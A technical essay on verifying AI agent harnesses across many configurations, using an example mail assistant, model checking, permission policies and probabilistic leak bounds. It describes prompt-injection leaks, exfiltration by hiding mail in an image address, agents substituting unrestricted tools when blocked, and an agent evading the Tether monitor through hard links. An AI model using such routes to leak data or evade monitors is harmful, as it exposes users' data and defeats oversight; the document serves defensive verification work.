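All of this requires that the harness also enforce the permissions for the new model. Some providers offer models with a built-in web search that runs on the provider's servers. These searches don't pass through the vendor's harness, so it can't block them when W is off or delay them when A is on. Before relying on the old result, the analyst should check that the new model can act only through calls that the harness processes, and that it cannot supply the approval itself.

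### How much time the method saves

Classen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a mine pump controller. The pump has to keep a shaft clear of water, but must not run when there is enough methane to cause an explosion. Their state machine of the controller and its surroundings has 457 states and 1,306 transitions. They divided it into features in two ways, which gave families of 4 and 64 variants. Modelling the 64 variants separately would take 29,760 states and 69,856 transitions.

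They checked six properties and searched for every violating variant each time. The table gives the average running times.

| Property | 4 variants, separately | 4 variants, together | 64 variants, separately | 64 variants, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump eventually stops when methane is critical | 9.4 s | 5.6 s | 57.7 s | 8.2 s |
| A property with many counterexamples | 25.7 s | 37.7 s | 139.0 s | 102.7 s |
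| The other four | 5.0–5.4 s | 4.2–4.5 s | 13.7–17.7 s | 4.9–5.3 s |

For five of the six properties, going from 4 to 64 variants added less than three seconds to the family-based search. For the sixth, the family-based search was slower with 4 variants and only 1.35 times faster with 64. Both programs were unoptimised prototypes, so the ratios are more informative than the times. All the results come from one small system, and the gain for another family depends on how much behaviour its configurations share.

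### Mistakes in the state machine

A wrong presence condition can make unsafe configurations look safe. If the analyst accidentally gives the step from Start to Read the condition W, configurations without W never read mail in the state machine. The search then finds leaks in only 40 configurations. It misses the 20 that have S but neither W nor A, because they are stuck in Start.

A static analysis can find this mistake before the search. Start has become a hidden deadlock, a state where some configurations get stuck while others can continue. The analysis also looks for dead transitions and false optional transitions. No valid configuration can take a dead transition. A step with the condition D ∧ ¬A would be one, and it would probably mean that the analyst had misunderstood either the harness or the feature model. A false optional transition has a presence condition that makes no difference.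 The mail assistant has two of these, approving a call and refusing one. Both have the condition A, but only configurations with A can reach Waiting. This redundancy is harmless and may make the table easier to read.

A SAT solver can answer each of these questions. Checking a machine with n states and m transitions takes at most n + 2m solver calls, which is 27 for the mail assistant. The analysis took about an hour for a model of a university's course platform with 44 features, more than five million configurations and 11,236 transitions.

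It is best to analyse components separately before combining them. In one version of the mine pump, eight variants lack all three features for handling a message about the water level, but the controller can still receive the message and then gets stuck. The complete model hides this fault because the methane level can keep rising and falling while the controller does nothing, so the system as a whole never stops. Combining components can also create new faults. When researchers joined a model of a coffee machine to a model of a soup dispenser, eight transitions became dead, although neither model had any on its own. One of these transitions required a machine that takes dollars, but customers could reach it only by ordering cappuccino, which only the machines that take euros sell.

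### Using an ordinary model checker

A quick check requires only an ordinary model checker. The analyst deletes all presence conditions and runs the checker on the merged machine. Every run of every configuration is also a run of this machine, so if a safety property holds for it, the property holds for the whole family. For "eventually" properties, the machine must also have no hidden deadlocks, because a configuration that gets stuck may appear to continue in the merged machine. If the check fails, the violation may affect all configurations, some or none. The check fails for the mail assistant because the merged machine can reach Leak.

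Dimovski (2018), in *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems*, makes this approach more useful by dividing the family into groups and merging only the configurations within each group. Each merged model is modal, meaning it has two kinds of transitions. A "may" transition exists in at least one configuration of the group, and a "must" transition exists in all of them. The checker can prove that something never happens using only the "may" transitions, but it also needs the "must" transitions to prove that something, such as cancelling a request, is always possible.

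For the mail assistant, four runs of an ordinary checker are enough:

1. Merge the 160 configurations with A. No transition to Leak remains, so all of them are safe.
2. Merge the 80 without A. The checker finds a leak through S, which is real for the 40 that have S.
3. Merge the 40 that have neither A nor S. The checker finds a leak through W, which is real for 20.
4. Merge the remaining 20. No transition to Leak remains, so they are safe.

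Grouping variants well can save a lot of time. On a model of a lift with nine features and 512 variants, Dimovski's method was 2.5 to 32 times faster than family-based checking without merging. One property was that a lift going up to the fifth floor doesn't change direction before it gets there. This property fails only in variants with a feature that keeps the doors open when the lift is overloaded, so Dimovski split the family by that feature. Choosing this split took knowledge of the system, and the method did not find it automatically.

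Dimovski also built an artificial example to test the limits of each approach. With 25 features, or about 34 million variants, checking each variant separately would have taken almost three years. The family-based search took 77 minutes, and a single run on the merged model took 2.54 seconds. With 26 features, the family-based search had not finished after two hours. The example is close to the best case for merging, because the property held in every variant and the checker never had to split the family.

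An analyst can also keep the presence conditions while using a general-purpose checker. Each option becomes a variable that starts with any value the feature model allows and never changes afterwards. Such a checker usually stops at the first counterexample, so the analyst excludes the configurations that satisfy that counterexample's presence condition and runs the checker again. For the mail assistant, the first run might return S ∧ ¬A and the second W ∧ ¬A. The third would then find no counterexample, which proves that the other 180 configurations are safe.

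Dedicated tools can find all the violating configurations in one run. Legay and colleagues describe one of these, ProVeLines, which also supports numeric features and timing. Other extensions add probabilities to assess how likely a violation is.

### Applying the idea to source code

Security researchers are trying to find vulnerabilities in a whole family of program variants by analysing its source code directly, without a separate state machine. *Towards Family-Based Vulnerability Discovery for Highly-Configurable Software Systems* (Bächle, Hofmayer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function in which a number chosen by an attacker can reach a sensitive operation only if two options are on, one for processing input and one for sending data. The paper's tool rewrites the code to turn build-time options into ordinary variables, so that a standard analysis tool can examine all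 variants together.

They compared the warnings from this family-based method with those from analysing a sample of variants separately. On axTLS, an encryption library, 95% of the 1,060 warnings came from both methods. On BusyBox, a collection of command-line tools, only 35% of about 14,400 did. Another 60% came only from the separate analyses, mainly because of limitations in the rewriting step, and 6% came only from the family-based method. The warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, so the percentages don't show how many real flaws either method missed. But although the family-based method covers every configuration in theory, it did not produce most of the warnings that the separate analyses gave for BusyBox. Bächle and colleagues are also developing a version that stores presence conditions in the analysis tool's own representation of the code, but they have not yet proved that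 this representation gives the correct result for each configuration.

Presence conditions are also useful after someone finds a flaw. *Automated Detection of Configuration-Specific Security Vulnerabilities via Patch Analysis* (Paixão, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares a security patch with the presence conditions of the code it changes, and derives a formula for all the variants that contained the flaw. If the mail assistant's vendor fixes a bug in the approval code, it can use such a formula to identify which customers need the update urgently.

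### When the method fails or isn't worth using

Family-based checking makes it easier to check many configurations, but a single configuration can already have too many states. When components run in parallel, their state counts multiply. The coffee machine has 14 states and the soup dispenser has 13, so together they have 182. If the mail assistant's harness allowed ten outside calls at once, each absent, waiting or approved, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to track. In *Simulation-Based Abstractions for Software Product-Line Model Checking*, Cordy, Classen and colleagues (2011) reduce this problem by merging states that allow the same behaviour, and calculate which configurations the merger is valid for. Merging can shrink a model considerably if many states are redundant, but it does little for states that differ in behaviour.

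The formulas can also take a lot of computation to process. In the worst case, the search returns to the same state many times, each time with a few more configurations. For n features, the worst-case bound that Classen and colleagues derive grows as 9ⁿ, whereas the number of separate checks grows only as 2ⁿ. The configurations of real systems usually share enough behaviour to keep the search far from this bound, but the family-based search can still be slower than separate checks, as the property with many counterexamples shows. *Variability Aware Fuzzing* (2026) describes limited scalability as a common problem of analyses that explore configurations systematically. It combines such an analysis with fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs but does not guarantee covering every run.

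The mail assistant has only 24 combinations of tools and approval, so a short script could check each one with any model checker. The family-based search directly returns a condition that an engineer can read, but an analyst could also work out that condition from the 24 results.

A more serious risk is that the state machine differs from the harness code. Suppose the harness resends a message after a timeout without asking for approval again. The repeat is a new call under the property, so the real system has a step from Approved to Leak with the condition S. If the analyst doesn't know about the resending and leaves this step out, the search reports 180 safe configurations. With the step included, 80 of those can leak and 100 are safe.

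To find such differences, the analyst can replace the neural model with a script that attempts every kind of call in each of the 24 combinations and compare the harness's responses with the table. The script should include timeouts, refused approvals and calls with invalid arguments, since programmers often handle these in separate code. Legay and colleagues also recommend tests that no configuration should be able to complete, which can reveal that the real system allows more than the model of it does. For the mail assistant, one such test is to try to send a message with A on and never answer the approval request. Even many tests can miss a rare case, so an analyst who needs more certainty has to derive the state machine from the code or verify the code itself.

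Because the permissive contract and the definition of mail content are both conservative, some of the 60 reported configurations may be false alarms. An operator who doesn't want to accept this result can turn on A, measure the model's failure rate, or change the harness. For example, the harness could block unapproved web calls once the assistant has read any mail. This removes the transition from Read to Leak through W and reduces the number of configurations that can leak from 60 to 40.

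## Using the ordering of permissions to reduce the number of checks

If an assistant with a send tool is safe, the same assistant without that tool should be safe too, because it can do less. This reasoning lets one check cover many configurations, and four checks are enough to decide whether mail can leak in each of the mail assistant's 240 configurations. The analyst needs only an ordinary model checker. However, the reasoning fails if removing a permission makes some new behaviour possible, and it doesn't apply to measured failure rates.

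### Why a safe setting covers the more restricted ones

Under the permissive contract, only the tools and the approval step matter, which leaves 24 valid settings. For two settings k and k′ with the same value of A, k ≤ k′ means that k′ has every tool that k has. For example, {C} ≤ {S, C}. The tool sets {S} and {W} are unordered because each has a tool the other lacks.

A safety property φ is monotone if its violation, once possible with some permissions, stays possible with more:

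if k ≤ k′ and k can violate φ, then k′ can violate φ

Equivalently, if k′ is safe, then every k ≤ k′ is safe. To prove this for the mail assistant, suppose k ≤ k′ and some run of k violates φ.

1. Setting k satisfies the presence condition of every transition in that run.
2. No presence condition in the assistant's state machine contains a negated tool, such as ¬S, so adding tools can't make a true condition false. Since A has the same value in both settings, k′ satisfies all the same conditions.
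3. The permissive contract lets the model make the same calls in k′ as in k. The same run is therefore possible in k′, and it violates φ there too.

The proof works for any safety property that is the same in both settings, but not for requirements about usefulness, since an assistant that can answer a customer with S may be unable to without it.

Step 2 can fail in a real harness. Suppose the assistant's replies can contain images. The harness loads them through the web tool when W is on, so approval applies, but loads them directly, without approval, when W is off. The model can hide mail content in an image's address, so removing W creates a leak, and the new transition has a condition containing ¬W. A check of {S, W, C, D} with approval would still pass, and the analyst would wrongly declare the 80 configurations with A but without W safe. To catch this, the analyst can search the presence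 conditions for negated tools and the harness code for branches that run only when a tool is missing.

Engineers can also restructure the software to remove such branches. In *Refactoring Delta-Oriented Product Lines to Achieve Monotonicity*, Damiani and Lienhardt (2016) pursued a similar goal for product lines that build each variant by applying changes to a base program.

The approval step (A) is not a permission, so the order compares two settings only if A is on in both or off in both. For leaks, the analyst could extend the order by counting a setting with A on as more restricted than the same setting with A off, because turning A on removes both transitions to Leak. For the property "the assistant never interrupts its user", turning A on instead adds transitions that violate the property.

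### Four checks for 240 configurations

| Tools checked | Approval | Result | Settings decided | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S, W, C, D} | On | Safe | All 16 with approval | 160 |
| {C} | Off | Safe | {C} and no tools | 20 |
| {S} | Off | Can leak | The 4 that include S | 40 |
| {W} | Off | Can leak | The 4 that include W | 40, of which 20 also have S |

The two safe results show that every configuration below them in the order is also safe, and the two leaks show that every configuration above them is unsafe. Together they give the same 180 safe and 60 unsafe configurations as the family-based search. M3 can't run code, so no configuration combines it with all four tools. The results still cover M3 because its settings lie below {S, W, C, D} and, under the permissive contract, the choice of model doesn't matter.

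At least four checks are needed. {C} without approval is safe, but adding either S or W makes it unsafe, so the analyst can't infer its safety from a larger safe setting and must check it directly. {S, W, C, D} with approval has no larger setting, so it also needs its own check. The only setting below {S} or {W} is the one without tools, which is safe, so the analyst can't infer either leak from a smaller unsafe setting and must check both. In general, the minimum number of checks is the number of largest safe settings plus the number of smallest unsafe ones.

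An analyst doesn't know these settings in advance. If violations seem unlikely, it makes sense to check the configuration with all the tools first, because if it passes, every configuration with fewer tools is also safe. If the check fails, the counterexample shows which tools the violation uses, so the analyst can remove one of them and check again. For the mail assistant, this also takes four checks, which correspond to the four runs on merged groups of configurations.

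The number of checks saved depends on how many tools a violation needs. Ten tools give 1,024 possible settings, but if the setting that allows all ten is safe, so are the rest, and one check is enough. If any five tools are safe together and any six are not, the analyst must check all 252 of the largest safe settings and all 210 of the smallest unsafe ones, for a total of at least 462 checks. A leak that required six tools, but could use any six, would be unusual, because most leaks need a way to read something and a way to send it out.

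Family-based methods require engineers to adapt each analysis to the whole family, which *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) calls "lifting". The order works with existing tools because each check concerns one ordinary system. Logan Murphy and Marsha Chechik, who co-wrote that paper, later presented "MONOPOLY: Product Line Analysis via Monotonicity" with Marc Carwehl and Juliane Päßler in October at VARIABILITY 2026, a conference on configurable software.

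### Comparing two policies with a solver

Real permissions usually do more than turn a tool on or off. An operator may allow the assistant to write to colleagues but not to customers, for example, and there are far too many such rules to list as options. Progent, a tool by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), can still order these permissions. Its policies consist of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the arguments. A call goes through if at least one allowing rule matches it and no forbidding rule does.

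Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. (This A is unrelated to the approval option.) A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it also withdraws some permissions. For example, replacing "any colleague" with "the office manager" is a narrowing, but replacing it with "the office manager and one customer" is an expansion.

A program can't compare the two sets call by call, because there are infinitely many possible arguments. Progent turns the rules for each tool into a formula over the arguments v:

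Φ_P(v) = ¬(f₁(v) ∨ … ∨ fₘ(v)) ∧ (a₁(v) ∨ … ∨ aₙ(v))

where the f's are the conditions of the forbidding rules and the a's are those of the allowing rules. It then uses an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to numbers, text and other data. The solver looks for arguments that satisfy Φ_P′(v) ∧ ¬Φ_P(v), meaning a call that only the new policy permits. If it proves that no tool has such a call, P′ is a narrowing.

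This would let the mail assistant's vendor extend the order to customers' own rules. Under the permissive contract, a result verified for one policy also holds for any narrower policy, provided that the harness has no fallback behaviour like the image loading. If a customer's policy expands the verified one, the vendor needs to run a new check.

In Progent, Shi and colleagues use the comparison while the agent is running. A language model writes a policy for the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the agent's permissions and requires approval for those that expand them, so a malicious email can't silently expand the permissions even if it manipulates the model that writes the policy. Only 6% of the updates in their tests expanded permissions.

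Progent reduced successful attacks on two benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results come from a mode that approved every expansion of permissions automatically, so they measure how well the generated policies blocked attacks without the protection that the ordering adds. When a person reviewed the policies, the AgentDojo rate fell to 0%.

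The results are evidence that enforcing rules on calls works, but they are averages over test tasks for particular agents, so they don't establish that every configuration of a product is safe. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

Comparing policies by the calls they permit is meaningful only if each policy permits the same calls every time. If a second language model judges each call, the verdict can change from one run to the next. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that twelve enforce permissions deterministically, either by fixed code or by asking the user. None of the 21 came with a proof that its enforcement was correct.

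### Permissions that run out

Comparing single calls is not enough when calls use up a permission. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. Its harness keeps an ordered list of permissions and counts each call against the first one that covers it and has uses left. The first permission allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. An administrator then widens the first permission to allow one deletion of either file.

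| Deletions in order | Before widening | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| File A, then file B | Both succeed | The harness blocks the second |
| File B, then file A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| File A, then file A again | The harness blocks the second | Both succeed |

After the change, deleting file A uses up the first permission. The remaining one covers only file A, so the agent can no longer delete file B, but it can delete file A again if someone restores it. Widening a permission has therefore broken a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. Comparing the two lists one call at a time would show no difference, because both allow the agent to start by deleting either file.

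A harness could avoid the first problem here by counting file A against the second permission, but no method of choosing between permissions works in general. Suppose that one permission covers a single deletion of file A or B, and another covers a single deletion of file A or C. When the agent deletes file A, the harness has to count the deletion against one of them before it is clear whether the agent will need to delete file B or file C next. If it uses the first permission, the agent can no longer delete B, and if it uses the second, the agent can no longer delete C. Shivakumar and colleagues trace this result to Adam Barth and John Mitchell's 2006 work on digital-rights licences.

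The order therefore has to compare whole sequences of calls. Let Adm(P) be the set of sequences that P admits, given the same results from the tools. Shivakumar and colleagues say that a revision from P to P′ preserves clients if

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

Client preservation requires Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′), so if the new policy P′ is safe, the old policy P is too. An engineer who revises a safe policy usually wants to show that the new one is also safe, which client preservation doesn't establish. In one test application, which emails a report, doubling the number of permitted sends kept every old workflow but also allowed a second approved send. To carry a safety result from P to P′, the engineer would need to prove Adm(P′) ⊆ Adm(P).

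Agenra proves preservation with a simulation, a relation between how much of each permission the old and new policies have used. The relation must hold at the start. From any related counts, if the old policy can charge a call, the new one must be able to charge it too, and the resulting counts must again be related. By induction, the new policy then admits every sequence the old one did. Some kinds of revision always meet these conditions, such as raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions that never fit the same call.

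Shivakumar and colleagues tested their checker on 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program that explored every admitted sequence found that 21 of the revisions preserved all workflows. The checker certified all 21 (16 by their form and five by a simulation) and none of the other 30. Because the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, the results don't show how often the checker would succeed on changes developers make in practice.

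It did certify one real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised its free quota from five messages to ten. But the certificate covers only successful messages within one quota period, because Dyad refunds failed messages and resets its quota over time, and the model of Dyad omits both. Similarly, if the vendor of the mail assistant limited outside messages per day, the four checks would remain valid only if the state machine also tracked how much of the limit was left.

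### Policies that depend on what the agent has read

A harness can track earlier events and still preserve the simple ordering of permissions. *Tether*, by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor for agents that run commands on a computer. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command reads, writes and sends, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It also attaches labels such as "Secret" to files and to the agent's context. When a command copies a secret file, the copy gets the same label, so the monitor can allow an upload of a report and later block the same upload after secret data has been added to the report.

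One policy is at most as permissive as another if, in every state, the second allows every action that the first allows. This order extends to whole sequences because the labels after an action depend only on the action and the earlier labels, so both policies reach the same state after the same actions. In Agenra's example, the policies reach different states because widening a permission changes which permission a call uses up. An analyst can test whether the order extends to sequences in any harness with memory by checking whether changing the policy alters the state that follows an allowed call.

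Tether also lets one policy require another, and a proof in the Lean proof checker guarantees that no added rule can allow what the required policy denies. A vendor could verify a required policy once and let each customer add its own rules. Every safety property of the required policy would then hold for each customer's policy, if that policy used the same starting labels and the same rules for updating labels.

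Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy for runs of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. The proofs use induction to show that each property holds in the starting state and that no allowed action can break it. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. The proofs cover every assignment of starting labels, so a new task with different secret files doesn't need a new proof.

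The proofs concern the actions that Tether infers from a command, and that inference can be wrong. In early tests, an agent instructed to evade the monitor succeeded 40% of the time, partly because the monitor did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After fixes, the rate fell to zero. On two benchmarks of recorded agent runs, the final version blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues had refined the policy on benchmark runs, so new attacks may be harder to catch. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 caught 89.2% of the same attacks when given the policy as text.

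Information can also be ordered. In *FAVA*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a refused action stays refused as the harness receives information about more sensitive data, so the harness doesn't need to check the action again. Other new information, such as a passed test that a rule requires or the output of a trusted redaction tool, can lift a refusal, and FAVA's guarantee excludes both of these cases.

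### Why failure rates need not follow the order

The order tells an analyst which violations are possible. A failure rate also depends on how often the model chooses each possible run. If P_k(r) is the probability of run r in setting k, the failure rate is

p_k = Σ P_k(r), summed over all runs r that violate the property

Removing a tool removes some runs from this sum, but it also changes the probabilities of the others, because the model receives a different list of tools and may try another way to finish the task.

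Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to send a summary to a client, and the property is that mail content goes only to people the user has named. With S and W and without approval, the model might send the summary to a wrong address in 1% of runs. Without S, it might post the summary on a public text-sharing site in 5% of runs so that the user can forward a link. Removing S raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, even though the assistant could have made the same post with both tools.

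Some harnesses encourage such substitutions. When Progent blocks a call, its default message to the agent is "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This helps with legitimate work, and the low attack rates suggest that it did little harm where the policy covered all the tools. In a harness that restricts only one tool, the same message could push the model towards an unrestricted one.

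There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Cartagena and Teixeira's comparison of runs with and without blocking was too small to detect a shift of a few points. It also left the blocked tools in the model's list, so it didn't test removing them, which changes what the model reads before it starts. Shi and colleagues report only an overall attack rate for each setup, so we can't tell whether misuse moved from one tool to another.

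A tester who measures a 1% failure rate with S and W therefore has no upper limit on the failure rate of the copy that has only W, and needs to test that copy separately. However, if the harness makes a violation impossible under the permissive contract, that violation is also impossible in every more restricted setting.

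## Bounding the probability of failure over a family

The family-based search found 60 configurations of the mail assistant that can leak mail. It doesn't distinguish a configuration that leaks in one task out of twenty from one that leaks in one out of a million, because it checks only whether the harness allows the call. If the harness allows it, safety depends on how often the model makes the call. The travel agency wants quick answers and may not want a person to approve every message, so it might accept a configuration whose failure rate stays under a limit. The analyst then has to find which configurations meet the limit, preferably without calculating each one's rate.

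### Markov chains and decision processes

The Markov chains used earlier for learned behaviour models are state machines with a probability on every transition. The probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. If x(s) is the probability of ever reaching Leak from state s, then x(Leak) = 1, x(s) = 0 for states that cannot reach Leak, and for all others

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′

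A family of Markov chains contains one chain for each configuration. The chains share a set of states, but the configuration determines which transitions exist and how likely they are.

In a Markov decision process, each state also has one or more available actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid that can head east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. A strategy is a rule that makes all the choices, and fixing one turns the process into a Markov chain. The probability of failure therefore depends on the strategy, and its lowest and highest values over all strategies bound it. To find the highest, a model checker replaces the sum above with the largest such sum over the available actions,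 so it doesn't have to try the strategies one by one.

### Accepting, rejecting and splitting groups

A single decision process can represent a whole family by choosing the configuration in the first step and then running its chain. This gives correct results, but the process contains a copy of every chain, so it grows with the family. *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps one copy of each state and allows a new choice of option wherever that option matters. Each configuration still corresponds to a strategy, the one that always chooses that configuration's option values, so its failure probability lies between the lowest and highest failure probabilities of the merged process.

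For a limit λ, the procedure is:

1. Merge all configurations into one decision process and put them on a to-do list as a single group.
2. Take a group off the list and calculate its lowest and highest failure probability.
3. If the highest is at most λ, accept every configuration in the group. If the lowest is above λ, reject every one.
4. Otherwise, split the group by the values of one option and put both parts on the list. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

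The procedure must end because the lower and upper bounds are equal for a group with one configuration. Splitting a group only removes choices from the merged process, so the tool builds that process only once.

For the mail assistant, suppose S is on, A is off, and the prompt and other tools are fixed. M1 attempts a harmful send in 0.002 of tasks, M2 in 0.01 and M3 in 0.05. The vendor also offers a filter on outgoing mail, which stops 90% of attempts and was not included in the original 240 configurations. The limit is 0.005 leaks per task.

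| Group | Lowest | Highest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six configurations | 0.0002 | 0.05 | Split by filter |
| Filter on | 0.0002 | 0.005 | All three pass |
| Filter off | 0.002 | 0.05 | Split by model |
| Filter off, M1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Passes |
| Filter off, M2 or M3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Both fail |

Analysing five groups instead of six configurations saves almost no work, especially as each group needs two bounds, but grouping saves more in larger families. Suppose the vendor adds ten on/off options, each of which lowers the attempt rate by at most 2%. The family grows to 6,144 configurations, but together the new options lower a rate by less than a fifth, since 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82. M2 without the filter still leaks in at least 0.0082 of tasks, and the highest rate in each group does not rise, so the same five analyses decide whether each configuration is safe.

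M3 with the filter meets the limit exactly, so it would fail if the filter stopped only 89% of attempts. Rounding can also change the result. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly more than 0.005 for 0.05 × 0.1, so a tool that compared this product directly with the limit would reject the configuration.

### From one task to a thousand

An assistant that just meets a limit of 0.005 per task has a probability of 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, of leaking at least once in 1,000 independent tasks. Even the best of the six configurations, at 0.0002, has an 18% chance. Keeping the chance below 1% would require a limit of about one leak in 100,000 tasks.

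These figures assume that tasks are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to runs of AI agents, proves that hidden conditions shared by repeated runs can only lower the chance of at least one success compared with this formula. The same inequality applies to failures. For example, if half of the vendor's customers have a leak rate of 0.01 and the other half have none, the average is still 0.005, but a randomly chosen customer has only a 50% chance of a leak in 1,000 tasks, because a leak is nearly certain for the first half only.

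### How merging loosens the bounds

In the filter example, both bounds are exact because each option matters at only one step. When an option matters at several steps, a strategy can choose a different value each time, and the merged process then includes behaviour that no configuration has. The search with presence conditions avoided this by carrying a formula along each path, but the merged decision process omits these formulas to keep the model small.

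Suppose the harness answers every harmful send with a warning, and the mail goes out only if the model repeats the call.

| Model | Attempts | Repeats after the warning | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.002 | 50% | 0.001 |
| M2 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 |
| M3 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.001 |

Each of the three variants leaks in 0.001 of tasks, well within the limit. But the merged process can use M3 for the attempt and M1 for the repetition, which gives an upper bound of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The opposite mixture gives a lower bound of 0.00004. These bounds are valid because the true value lies between them, but they are too wide to show whether the variants meet the limit until the analyst splits the group by model.

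### How much work the method saves

Češka and colleagues compared their method with the faster of two alternatives: checking each configuration separately and using the large process that contains a copy of every chain.

| Benchmark | Configurations | Quantity bounded | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole in unknown conditions | 1,327,104 | Expected time until failure | 77 to 2,200 |
| Finding the way through a maze | 1,048,576 | Expected time to the goal | 46 to 26,000 |
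| Managing the power of a disk | 32,768 | Expected energy use | 3 to 29 |
| Network of body sensors | 1,024 | Reliability | 1 to 3 |
| Recovery of a ring of computers | 576 | Expected recovery time | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The figure of 26,000 is probably too high, because the paper's run times for that case, about 28,000 seconds and 5 seconds, imply a speedup of roughly 5,600. The large gains also came from computing expected times, not probabilities. The same algorithm computes both, but the sensor network is the only benchmark here that resembles a bound on a failure rate, and its family was too small to gain much.

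On the ring of computers, the method was up to five times slower than checking each configuration separately. All the computers in a ring must follow the same rule for tossing a coin, but the merged process could give each computer its own rule, which speeds up recovery. The resulting strategies mixed options so thoroughly that they were little help in deciding where to split the family.

The limit affects the running time most. For the pole, where the configurations' values range from 3.35 to 3.82, the analysis took 58 seconds with a limit of 3.79 and about 28 minutes with a limit of 3.73. To see why, suppose ten on/off options each add the same amount to the failure rate. If only the configuration with all ten on exceeds the limit, the procedure analyses 21 groups. If configurations exceed it whenever six or more options are on, the procedure analyses 923 groups, nearly as many as the 1,024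 configurations. The method therefore works best when nearly all configurations pass or nearly all fail. Češka and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit every problem.

### Later extensions

The 2019 prototype could not express some rules between options, so for the sensor network the researchers dropped a few of these rules and analysed a larger family than the real one. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) combines the bounds with a solver that accepts any logical constraint, such as D → A. The solver fixes some options, and the model checker calculates bounds over the rest. If even the best remaining case violates the limit, the solver discards every configuration with those fixed options.

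The method also separates the settings an operator controls from those it doesn't. Suppose a provider may switch the mail assistant between M1, M2 and M3 without notice. The operator then needs a single filter setting that keeps the leak rate at or below 0.005 for all three, and turning the filter on achieves this.

*Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (2021) changes the search by adding counterexamples from individual configurations to the bounds over groups. *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024) extends the search to families in which each member is itself a decision process, and looks for one strategy that works for a whole group before splitting the group.

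A failure rate averaged over all tasks can also be the wrong quantity. If hostile messages arrive in a tenth of tasks and cause all the leaks, an overall rate of 0.005 means that 5% of hostile messages succeed. The operator may prefer to limit this conditional probability,

Pr(leak | hostile) = Pr(leak and hostile) / Pr(hostile)

Maximising the top and bottom of the fraction separately gives wrong answers. Suppose one configuration has 0.004 / 0.1 = 4% and another has 0.001 / 0.01 = 10%. The largest numerator divided by the largest denominator is 4%, although the true maximum is 10%. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid the fraction. For a limit λ, they calculate the maximum of

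Pr(leak and hostile) − λ · Pr(hostile)

If the value is positive, some strategy exceeds the limit. With λ = 5%, the value is −0.001 for the first configuration and +0.0005 for the second, so only the second fails.

In their experiments, published in May 2026, analysing a family of about 100 million chains took 29 seconds. A family with 1.8 × 10¹⁴ members, which tested an airport monitor for missed alarms, took 21 seconds. The analysis of another with 8.6 × 10¹¹ did not finish within fifteen minutes, so a family's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to analyse. They also compared methods on 318 single decision processes. In floating-point arithmetic, an older method gave wrong values on 171 of them, while the best version of the new method was always correct. An analyst whose results lie close to the limit should check which arithmetic the tool uses.

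### Where the probabilities come from

All of these benchmarks start from known probabilities. For a language model, evaluators have to estimate the probabilities from test runs, and they have little experience doing so. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies of agent safety and found only one that treats safety probabilistically.

That study, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), bases its Markov chains on only 30 recorded runs per task. For household agents, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the chain's results are within 0.1 of the true probabilities would have taken between 530 and 100,000 runs. An error of 0.1 may be tolerable in a monitor that gives early warnings, but it is twenty times the mail assistant's limit.

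The number of rates to estimate depends on how the options interact. If the attempt rate depends only on the model and prompt, and the filter stops the same share of attempts in every configuration, the analyst needs twelve attempt rates and one filter rate to cover 24 configurations. If the filter works better against some models than others, or each extra tool changes how the model behaves, every configuration may need its own tests. Those tests would directly give an estimated failure rate for each configuration, so the method would add nothing. Prompts and models interacted strongly in the experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira, so the assumption of separate effects needs testing.

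A Markov chain also ignores history, except for what its states record. One household rule in *ProbGuard* forbids the agent from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the states have to record whether that time has passed. The mail assistant's states could record whether the model has already refused a hostile message. Each addition spreads the test runs over more states, which makes the estimates less precise.

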